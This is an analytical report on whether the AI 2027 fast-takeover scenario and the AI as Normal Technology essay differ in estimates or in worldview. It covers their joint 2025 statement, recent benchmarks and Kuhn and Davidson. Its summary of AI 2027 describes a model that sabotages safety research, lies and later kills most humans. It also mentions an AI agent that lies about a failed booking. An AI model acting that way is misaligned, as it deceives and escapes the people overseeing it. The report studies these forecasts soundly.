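# Do the fast-takeover and normal-technology accounts of AI differ in their estimates or in their worldview?

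## The two accounts and three ways they could differ

Two accounts of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) published in April 2025 now stand for opposite ends of the public argument. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research, pass the best humans at every mental task by the end of 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone in 2030. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology that may transform the economy over decades while people stay in charge of it. This report calls these the fast-takeover account and the normal-technology account.

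Before deciding which account is right, it helps to know what kind of disagreement this is. If the two camps only expect different dates, time and better data should bring them closer together. If they mean different things by "progress" or "control", more data may not help much, and a policymaker who averages their dates will be combining numbers that measure different things.

### From automated coding to takeover, or to a slowdown

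The fast-takeover story's lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they wrote it because many people talked about AI takeover but hardly anyone had described one from beginning to end. On the large points, such as misalignment and the government's involvement, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. It then filled in details that it knew were individually improbable.

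The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Its pace depends on the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate, so when the multiplier reaches 10, overall progress is about five times as fast as before.

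In the story the multiplier stands at 1.5 early in 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. The authors do allow for friction. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, a workforce that they equate with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, and yet research goes only four times as fast, because coding is one input among several and extra coders bring diminishing returns. What keeps the multiplier climbing is that OpenBrain then trains its models in the skills that still hold research back, chiefly the judgement about which experiments to run. *AI 2027* has four milestones on this path, with these dates in the ending where the race continues:

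| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

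To date each step, the authors estimate how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, then shorten that time by the speed-up they expect from AI. At a constant multiplier of 10, ten years of human work on algorithms would take one year. If the multiplier rises along the way, the work takes less time. This process, in which AI systems improve their successors and each round speeds up the next, is called recursive self-improvement. The takeoff is the period in which it takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond.

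AI 2027 treats these dates as uncertain. It estimates that the climb of 2027, from a model that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything, could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, taking from about ten weeks to five years. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

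The story is as much about control as speed. Training rewards Agent-4, the September 2027 model, for succeeding at tasks, but the company can check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 therefore develops goals different from those the company specified, and it quietly sabotages research that might expose this. The safety team finds signs of the sabotage, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. By then a Chinese rival, which stole an earlier model in February, is two months behind. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

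In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice, and it directs the building of a robot industry in 2028. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty that replaces them with a single model loyal to neither country, and in mid-2030 that model kills almost all humans with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, catch the copies telling contradictory lies and shut the model down. They build replacements that reason in readable English, and in April 2028 one of these leads to a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials.

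The happier ending delays superintelligence by only four months. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a version in which things went well even though a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve the safety problem, but couldn't make it seem realistic. So in the story, the committee's vote affects who controls superintelligence far more than when it arrives.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

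Narayanan and Kapoor begin from the history of earlier technologies. They separate the invention of AI methods from innovation (making products) and from diffusion, in which people and organisations take up a technology and rearrange their work around it. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms taking up that tool in large numbers is diffusion. In a slide deck that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, which gives four stages.

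| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding among researchers |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | The last-mile problem; capability running ahead of reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
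| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, which produced the fast-takeover story, quotes at length much of the detail behind the right-hand column. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that at the invention stage, researchers crowd around popular ideas; the field neglected neural networks for decades, and it may now be making the same mistake by concentrating too much on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Product developers face a gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions.

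The normal-technology account relies heavily on evidence about early adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In high-stakes settings, safety concerns slow adoption. Tools that predict criminal risk or child maltreatment mostly still use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and when hospitals adopted Epic's program for predicting sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases. Slow adoption also slows product development, because developers have to learn from how products perform in real use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop this way, since developers could not safely make each round of testing much larger than the one before. Adaptation takes longest. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories, which brought gains only after owners had reorganised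 the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important claim for comparing the two accounts is that AI's effects would be slow however much progress in AI methods sped up. They argue that benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, the point at which developers put a capability into users' hands. On that view, a company doing research at fifty times the normal speed would have many more inventions but would still have to wait for the same hospitals, courts and factories to adopt them.

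The AI Futures Project answers that the fastest adopters set the pace, and that the only ones that matter are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own models for research. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. The study is good evidence that individuals will take up a general tool quickly, but weaker evidence about institutions, since a doctor can check a treatment plan against a chatbot without changing how the hospital runs.

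Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control follows from the same picture. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, and they rely on familiar methods such as auditing a system before use and monitoring it afterwards. They call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. In his slides, Narayanan writes that the effects will take decades, that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same", and that on catastrophic risk "we have work to do but we're on track". The AI Futures Project accepts that this kind of control can work for systems near human level but expects it to fail once systems go well beyond that.

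### Two neighbours and a flooded town

Suppose a flood destroys six hundred houses in a town, and two neighbours, Ada and Tom, disagree about how long rebuilding will take. Both assume that each building crew finishes ten houses a year. Ada expects twenty crews, so she estimates three years. Tom expects five, so he estimates twelve. This is a parameter difference, meaning that they accept the same variables and the same links between them but give one variable different values. They could bet on how many crews will have arrived by spring, and if the count is twelve, both would revise their estimates to five years.

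Now suppose Tom thinks the number of crews doesn't matter, because nobody can build until the insurers pay, and the insurers will wait eight years for the river authority to draw a new flood map. Ada's calculation leaves out the map. This is a structural difference, a disagreement about which variables and causal links exist, so each neighbour needs a different model. The sign of it is that the same evidence changes one estimate much more than the other. If thirty crews turn up in spring, Ada cuts her estimate to two years and Tom leaves his alone. They can still bet on the result, because they agree on what counts as a finished house.

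A disagreement can move from one of these cases to another. Ada might add a waiting time to her sum, set it to zero and invite Tom to change it to eight years. If he agrees that the new sum captures his reason, they are back to arguing about a number. But if he thinks the insurers will pay only after the first new houses have survived a flood, then the wait and the building depend on each other, and adding a single number to the sum can't capture that.

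Tom could also mean something else by "rebuilt": that the old families have come back and the school is full, where Ada means six hundred roofs. He distrusts arithmetic about a one-off disaster and relies on what happened to other flooded towns, and he doubts that anyone should live on that plain at all. Differences like these, in concepts, in what counts as evidence or in values, are differences in worldview. Five years on, they could look at the same street and Ada would say the job was done while Tom said it had hardly begun. They cannot settle this with a bet because they cannot agree on its wording. If Ada is wrong, correcting her figure for the crews would not help, because she was counting the wrong thing.

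If the two camps differ in parameters, they should be able to use the same model of takeoff, bet on its predictions, and shift their views in the same direction on the same news. If they differ in worldview, attempts to restate one side's claims in the other's terms should keep failing, and events should eventually make one side's whole way of describing AI look mistaken. If they differ in structure, news of faster AI research should shorten one camp's timeline and barely change the other's. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about arbitrary speed-ups implies that their own timeline would barely change. None of these signs is conclusive alone. People turn down bets for reasons of money or reputation, and two people can agree on a number while meaning different things by it.

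### What the participants call it

Narayanan and Kapoor use the third label, worldview, for their own account. They write that their essay has "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and they have since developed this idea into a fuller theory of why the two camps talk past each other. In the essay, they describe what they take to be the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and decline to answer counterarguments point by point. But they say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, so they mean the worldview to be open to evidence.

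The other side's diagnosis is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project, Alexander's team, writes that "Our biggest disagreement with them is paradigmatic," which suggests a difference in worldview. But the team explains the disagreement with a forecast that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and emerge capable enough to make the limits described by the normal-technology side irrelevant. It refers readers to its quantitative forecasts for support. In the same reply, the team calls AI self-improvement the key point of disagreement and remarks that it is "something of a sideshow" in the normal-technology essay. If the two sides differed only over a parameter, they would normally agree on which one it was.

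In discussing self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project turns one kind of difference into another. Narayanan and Kapoor see two decades of road testing as a limit that the world imposes. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months and concludes that the real variable is data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example, which it treats "less as a speed limit than a parameter to enter into the models". This is like Ada adding a waiting time to her sum, but it is less clear whether Tom should accept it. A commenter under the reply objected that evolution may have already given learners the necessary skills, in which case the teenager tells us little about data efficiency. The translation also leaves out the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for the cars' slow progress, which was safety. Mistakes on the road are dangerous, and this limited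 how much larger each round of testing could be than the last. They add that societies probably will not, and should not, let experiments on people or organisations grow quickly, which limits any knowledge that AI could gain only from such experiments. Lifland has taken the translation a step further by inviting critics to enter their own values in his team's model.

Each side benefits from its own diagnosis of the disagreement. Those who call it a difference in worldview can argue without giving probabilities, while those who call it a difference in estimates and invite critics to fill in parameters keep the debate within their own model. Both labels therefore need checking, and the order in which they are checked matters.

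The comparison starts with what both sides already accept, because members of the two camps wrote a joint statement in 2025 and anything in it is not in dispute. Vocabulary comes next, since the two sides can seem to agree or disagree only because they use words differently. "Superintelligence" needs separate treatment, because if the term has no definite meaning, neither does a date for it. The forecasts must then be matched by year and level of capability, as two forecasts about different decades can both be true. They must also be separated from recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their thesis as description, prediction and prescription at once, whereas *AI 2027* expresses the hope that its scenario will not happen. Only after these steps is it worth putting normal-technology assumptions into a takeoff model, the most direct test for a parameter difference, and asking in forecasting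 experiments which near-term events would change anyone's mind. Comparing economists with AI researchers can show whether the same split exists between professions. Sorting the arguments by what they disagree about comes last, because it draws on all the other results.

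## Listing what both sides accept: the joint work of 2025

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed two-day workshop on how far AI could take over AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the workshop report, lists participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Among them were Thomas Larsen, from the fast-takeover team, and Sayash Kapoor, from the normal-technology side. Larsen, Kapoor and others tried to find questions about the next few years on which the two camps held strong and opposing views, and were surprised that they could not.

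Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher who had also attended the workshop, wrote the first draft of a joint document from conversations there and at The Curve, a conference that brings together people from rival AI circles. Both sides rewrote it until it represented their views, and the magazine *Asterisk* published it in November. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

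If the two camps expect much the same of the next few years, they must disagree about what happens later or about the reasons for their shared expectations. The overlap also rules out the quickest way to settle the dispute, a bet on near-term events, because people who expect the same thing cannot bet against each other.

### On either side of strong AGI

The first two points distinguish the period before "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) from the period after it. The five signatories use the term for something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

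Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. When it takes over part of AI research, another part limits the overall pace, so research speeds up, "but not dramatically so". AI mostly serves as a tool and cannot work alone for long periods. Industries hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build new workflows around them.

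The five also agree that things would not be normal at all after strong AGI, at least if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade. This is close to true by definition, because displaced workers can move to new tasks only while people adapt better than machines, and strong AGI is a machine that adapts at least as well as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if strong AGI arrives within the decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. This matters because the worldview they offered in April had no probabilities attached, and they now name a result that would count against it.

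They do not expect that result. They think no company will build strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because strong AGI requires a feedback loop with the real world, and that loop limits the pace. Their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came by a slower route, though they consider the endpoint of that route too distant to foresee or plan for. The other three see today's systems as forerunners of strong AGI. They think it will more likely than not arrive within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI fully automates AI research. The two sides therefore disagree about the date and about whether developing strong AGI requires feedback from the outside world, as the first group thinks, or can happen mostly inside AI companies, as the other three think.

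The agreement about the period before strong AGI is also weaker than it appears. In the fast-takeover story, OpenBrain's research is already going 25 times as fast by August 2027. Strong AGI, as the five define it, would arrive between then and December, since the August system has mastered only AI research. It is hard to call a 25-fold speed-up before strong AGI undramatic. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen address this in a footnote, saying that AI will stop being normal as it approaches strong AGI, and perhaps somewhat before the first such system exists. The footnote lets them sign the point honestly, but it exempts the period in which their story's takeoff begins.

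### Exams and errands

All five expect AI to match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. They think a single system, without special tuning for each test, could do this by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They extend the claim to tests with "AGI" in their names, including the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

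The two sides would draw different conclusions from a perfect benchmark score. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure what people take them to measure. A model could resolve the issues in SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but they think it is smaller. They treat some benchmarks, such as the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

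This is a fairly pure difference in estimates. Both sides accept that there is a gap between test scores and useful work, but they disagree about its size. In principle, someone could measure the gap by checking how much a given rise in scores adds to what engineers get done.

Fourth, none of the five would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a normal website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time but would not send the customer to London by accident. An AI system might get lost in the website's menus, fail to book a flight and then lie about it. The five say much the same of online shopping, tax returns and scheduling. They blame the long tail of errors, the many rare things that can go wrong. A system can do well on average, yet its worst mistakes can be far worse than any person's. They expect AI to be reliable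 enough to be useful where a person can easily check the work, but think it may still be unusable in 2029 in settings that demand very high reliability.

People with very different estimates can sign the statement "None of us would be that surprised", whether they give such failures a 30% chance or a 90% chance. According to a footnote, the fast-takeover authors think developers will fix these flaws at some point, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

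On the same point, the five make a firmer forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They write that in early 2029 the world will look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. Narayanan and Kapoor agree because they are confident that strong AGI is not coming any time soon. The other three agree "though only barely", since their median dates for it run from 2030 to 2035 and they think it could well come a year or two after the forecast ends.

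The fifth point is that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. The five admit they can specify little beyond that, and write that someone in 1990 who tried to predict what the internet would do to society would have got some things right and missed whole categories of change. Narayanan and Kapoor even think that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, in the sense that industrial machines automated most physical ones, leaving people to control AI and decide how to use it. The other three expect AI to be only briefly as important as the internet before it becomes more important than any earlier technology. The phrase "at least as big a deal as the internet" covers both expectations because it sets no upper limit.

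### How the predictions stood in October 2026

Less than a year after the joint statement, parts of it already look too cautious. One example is the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% on the standard testing set-up and 99.9% on a second set-up that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% score is the fairer comparison with other models. It is short of saturation, but the score rose most of the way there in six months, and the signatories had allowed until 2027 or 2028.

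SWE-bench shows why saturation can be hard to forecast. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark's most widely used version as flawed. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while the exposure in training makes them look better. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about what benchmarks measure, but the errors do not always favor their case.

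The usual measure of autonomous work is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model when Carlini was drafting. A later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is about two working days, which casts doubt on the agreed description of AI as a tool that cannot work alone for long periods. But the signatories never said how long a long period is, and a model that fails half the time on tasks with clear instructions cannot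 be relied on to work unsupervised. Toner and colleagues point out that evaluators rarely test "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, involve other people and produce results that are hard to measure, because clean tasks are easier to grade.

The forecast that looks most likely to fail is that AI will not independently discover new science before 2029. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Outside mathematicians have had little time to read the manuscripts. Even a valid Lean proof only establishes that the formal statement follows from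 its premises. A person still has to judge whether that statement captures the original problem and whether the result is new. If a fair number of the papers pass these checks, and if mathematics counts as science, the forecast will have failed more than two years before its deadline.

All five signed that forecast, so all five would have been too cautious, but the failure would damage the two sides' positions to different degrees. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had only just agreed to it, and their larger account predicts early discoveries by AI. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the damage depends on why they signed. In the April essay they argued that AI would struggle to advance knowledge because that often requires experiments on people or organisations, which mathematics does not need. They could fairly answer that mathematics, like chess, is limited mainly by computing power, while drug trials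 and economic policy are not. That answer would preserve their argument about experiments, but the sentence they signed made no exception for mathematics. The errands prediction runs to the end of 2029 and remains open.

### Advice for governments

The last six points are mostly about policy, and the five authors say they chose measures that make sense whichever future arrives. On three of the six points, they note no remaining dispute.

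| Point | What all five accept | What stays disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Alignment | Nobody has solved the problem of training AI to act on human values and expectations, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on AI far above human level |
| 7. Critical systems | Current AI must not have autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | The fast-takeover authors might accept handing over important decisions one day, after rigorous proof of safety |
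| 8. Transparency | Developers should have to disclose safety measures; auditors, whistleblowers and outside researchers need support | The five note nothing |
| 9. State expertise | Governments need technical staff who can evaluate models and coordinate defences | The five note nothing |
| 10. Diffusion | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and it teaches people what AI can and cannot do | The five note nothing |
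| 11. Secret intelligence explosion | Rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic | Whether AI that improves AI would produce such gains |

The signatories give the same advice on alignment, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one helpful safeguard among several. The other three signatories think the rest of these safeguards work on weaker systems but will fail on increasingly superhuman ones, which makes alignment essential. A government could follow the shared advice for years and find out which side was right only when a system became strong enough to defeat the other safeguards.

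Some points with an empty box in the last column are still disputed. The five signatories want the law to require transparency from developers of the most advanced AI. The CSET participants generally favoured transparency, but disagreed about how much should be compulsory and whether companies should report to the public or privately to the government. Some with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues add that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they disclose. The five did not address such questions.

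The eleventh point is closest to the centre of the dispute. The fast-takeover camp thinks that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of capability gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. The joint statement also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor conceding that their thesis could be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their April argument for slow impact did not depend on the pace of AI research, so news from the laboratories should hardly have affected it. Given the concession, such news should count against their view at least a little, which makes the two camps slightly easier to compare.

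In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They claimed that the companies are close to fully automating that research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined the claim and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. A letter from insiders makes it a little less likely that an explosion would begin entirely in secret. It bears less on the disputed part of the point, because a company could automate its research and still find, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, that the outside world determines the speed of progress.

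### A shared forecast for 2027

Members of the two camps had argued in public before the workshop. The AI Futures Project lists three debates: Kokotajlo against Kapoor, Kokotajlo against Narayanan, and Lifland against Kapoor. Narayanan also discussed the subject with Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher.

An exchange in Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025), a podcast episode from June, helps explain why the later search for near-term disagreements found none. Kokotajlo asked Narayanan when a scenario of his own would begin to diverge from *AI 2027*. Narayanan answered that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025, with differences building up over decades. Kokotajlo also expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In his story, AI improves quickly inside the companies during 2027, while the economy outside looks much as before, and the visible transformation begins in 2028.

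A forecast about everyday life in 2027 therefore could not distinguish the two accounts. Ada and Tom, the neighbours in the flooded town, would also agree that nobody will have a finished roof by the first Christmas, but that agreement would not show whether rebuilding will take three years or twelve. The joint statement has the same weakness, because its firmest predictions stop at 2029, near the point where the two accounts' predictions start to differ. Readers who take the long list of agreements as a sign that the camps have moved closer together will overestimate how much they share. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, includes a section on why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

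The podcast debaters disagreed about what happens once superintelligence exists. Kokotajlo thinks it could automate the economy in about a year, while Narayanan's picture suggests something like twenty. Kokotajlo starts from the wartime conversion of US car factories to aircraft production, then asks how much faster the best people work than typical professionals. In fields where the best are several times faster, he argues, it would be a strange coincidence if the physical limit lay just above the best performance so far, so a superintelligence could probably go faster still. He roughly estimates that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. If superintelligent AI were another three to five times faster than the best human managers, a conversion that took as long as a world war would take a third to a fifth of that time.

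Narayanan replied that speeding up one step usually exposes the next bottleneck. People once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times faster because workers could look up facts without going to the library, but looking things up was only one step. A fast surgeon makes little difference to a hospital whose other departments work at the usual speed. Kokotajlo answered that his comparison already includes the bottlenecks, since SpaceX has to design, buy equipment, test and repair its assembly line as Boeing does, and it still comes out ahead overall.

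That reply has some force, since it is about whole companies, while Narayanan's examples concern single steps. But it rests on one company in one industry, and Kokotajlo chose that company because it did unusually well. It also leaves open whether a whole economy, with its courts, building permits and power supply, would speed up by the same factor as one firm. Historians of industry could study the quantity the two men disagree about, so data might settle this part of the dispute.

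After half an hour, one of the hosts complained that the guests agreed about so much that he could not tell where they differed. Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan doubted superintelligence would come soon and, separately, doubted that it would transform the economy quickly even if it did. Narayanan agreed. This briefly reduced the dispute to two estimates, the date superintelligence would arrive and the time it would then take to transform the economy. Narayanan then added that he doubted whether superintelligence, on some definitions, would ever exist, so it was no longer clear what the first estimate meant.

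*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses the other half of Narayanan's case, the claim that real-world testing limits how fast AI can improve. Cotra restates the claim as two delays. Developers have to wait while a travel-booking agent or a self-driving car meets the failures it needs to learn from, and people may not want to be its test subjects. As a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* pointed out, Narayanan said in that conversation that he would revise his view considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Yet in the joint statement, the fast-takeover side says it would not be surprised if AI still could not book a flight reliably in 2029. Its account therefore depends very little on the event that would change Narayanan's mind.

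### The search for better measurements

Kapoor and colleagues end the joint statement by saying that they are working together on metrics that would show in advance which of the two futures is coming. Others had started on the same problem. Steve Newman, a co-founder of the start-up that became Google Docs, set up the Golden Gate Institute for AI in 2025 with Rachel Weinberg, who founded The Curve, and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman. In Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, Newman explains that *AI 2027* put superintelligence as little as three years away, while researchers at Epoch AI had just given an interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman, who had worked in technology for forty years, could not tell how the two claims related.

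His institute's AI Watersheds project asked people with opposing views to name the questions that divide them, then propose measurements relevant to those questions. The measurements did not have to settle a question, only to give both sides better data to argue about. The Golden Gate Institute for AI says the underlying problem is that separate communities have too few places for candid discussion.

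Newman also helped to organise or write up the CSET workshop, whose January 2026 report included a list of indicators. The list covers only the automation of AI research and has a different group of authors, though Larsen is among them, so it is not the set of metrics that the five had promised. Some indicators are tests, ordered from writing software through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting a research strategy. Others would have to come from the companies, such as how they divide computing power between experiments designed by people and by AI, or how long they use a new model internally before releasing it.

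Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the top two rungs of the ladder, which are proposing ideas and setting strategy. Full automation depends on those rungs, so clear evidence about them might appear only shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

The greater difficulty is that participants imagined the research process differently and kept talking past each other. Toner and colleagues describe four patterns that automated research might follow:

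- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of AI research until it does nearly all of it, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of the work, but the discoveries it makes are too few to keep the process going, and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up only some parts of research, and the parts it cannot do limit the whole.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work which AI cannot yet do.

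Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, relates the share of work AI does to the speed of research. If AI does a share *p* of the original work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when *p* is 50%, ten times at 90% and a thousand times at 99.9%. An explosion requires *p* to keep climbing towards 100%, while in the Amdahl pattern it stops somewhere below. Between these two patterns, the two sides could be disagreeing about a single number, the level *p* reaches. The expanding pie is harder to describe this way, because the list of tasks keeps growing and nobody knows in advance what the new ones will be. Someone could still estimate *p* each year, but no value measured today would fix a ceiling. Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings of the last two patterns from a post in which Kapoor compared his own view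 with *AI 2027*.

They conclude that it will be hard to settle the disagreement with evidence in advance, because each camp can explain results that seem to count against it. If the best models are poor at using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress will see a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress will blame clumsy software and predict a quick recovery. If AI has automated a growing share of research tasks, the second person will see the start of an acceleration. The first will say that those were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and checkable results, and that rapid progress on them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

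The report suggests evidence that might overcome this problem. The camps disagree partly about sample efficiency (how little data a system needs to learn a new task) and about how far experts in other fields must rely on repeated trial and error. If AI that excels at AI research also learns unrelated work from a few examples, and simulations can replace most real-world trials, its abilities should spread quickly beyond the laboratories. If it needs large amounts of new data for each field, or years of experiments, the outside world will have time to react. Toner and colleagues propose tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI takes over more of the research, and how well training in simulation carries over to real work.

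## Checking whether the same words mean the same things

The people who talked past each other at the CSET workshop had a problem that philosophers of science have studied since the 1960s. Two groups of experts can argue for years using the same word to mean different things. If that has happened here, part of the dispute should go away once each side defines its terms. Philosophers disagree about how bad the problem can get.

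### Kuhn, Davidson and the missing common measure

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions. He claimed that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that their supporters have no neutral standard for comparing them. The two sides disagree about which problems a theory must solve, and they use the same words with different meanings. Astronomers before Copernicus, for example, counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth. When they said that the planets circle the earth, they were wrong, but they also meant a different set of bodies by "planets" than later astronomers did.

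The philosopher Donald Davidson objected in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend admires the handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To decide which, you have to assume that he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and that it is moving. Davidson concluded that people can recognise a disagreement only if they share many other beliefs. Two schemes with nothing in common could not conflict, because they would have no common subject. He also thought that in small cases like the yawl, there is no sharp line between a difference in belief and a difference in concepts.

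Kuhn later defended a weaker claim in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), that only small clusters of terms, usually ones defined through one another, cause problems in translation. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. A modern reader can often replace their "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen", but not always, and no modern word replaces "phlogiston" itself, because its meaning depends on the rest of the old chemistry. A historian can still learn to use the old words correctly, as a child learns a first language, and then explain them to others.

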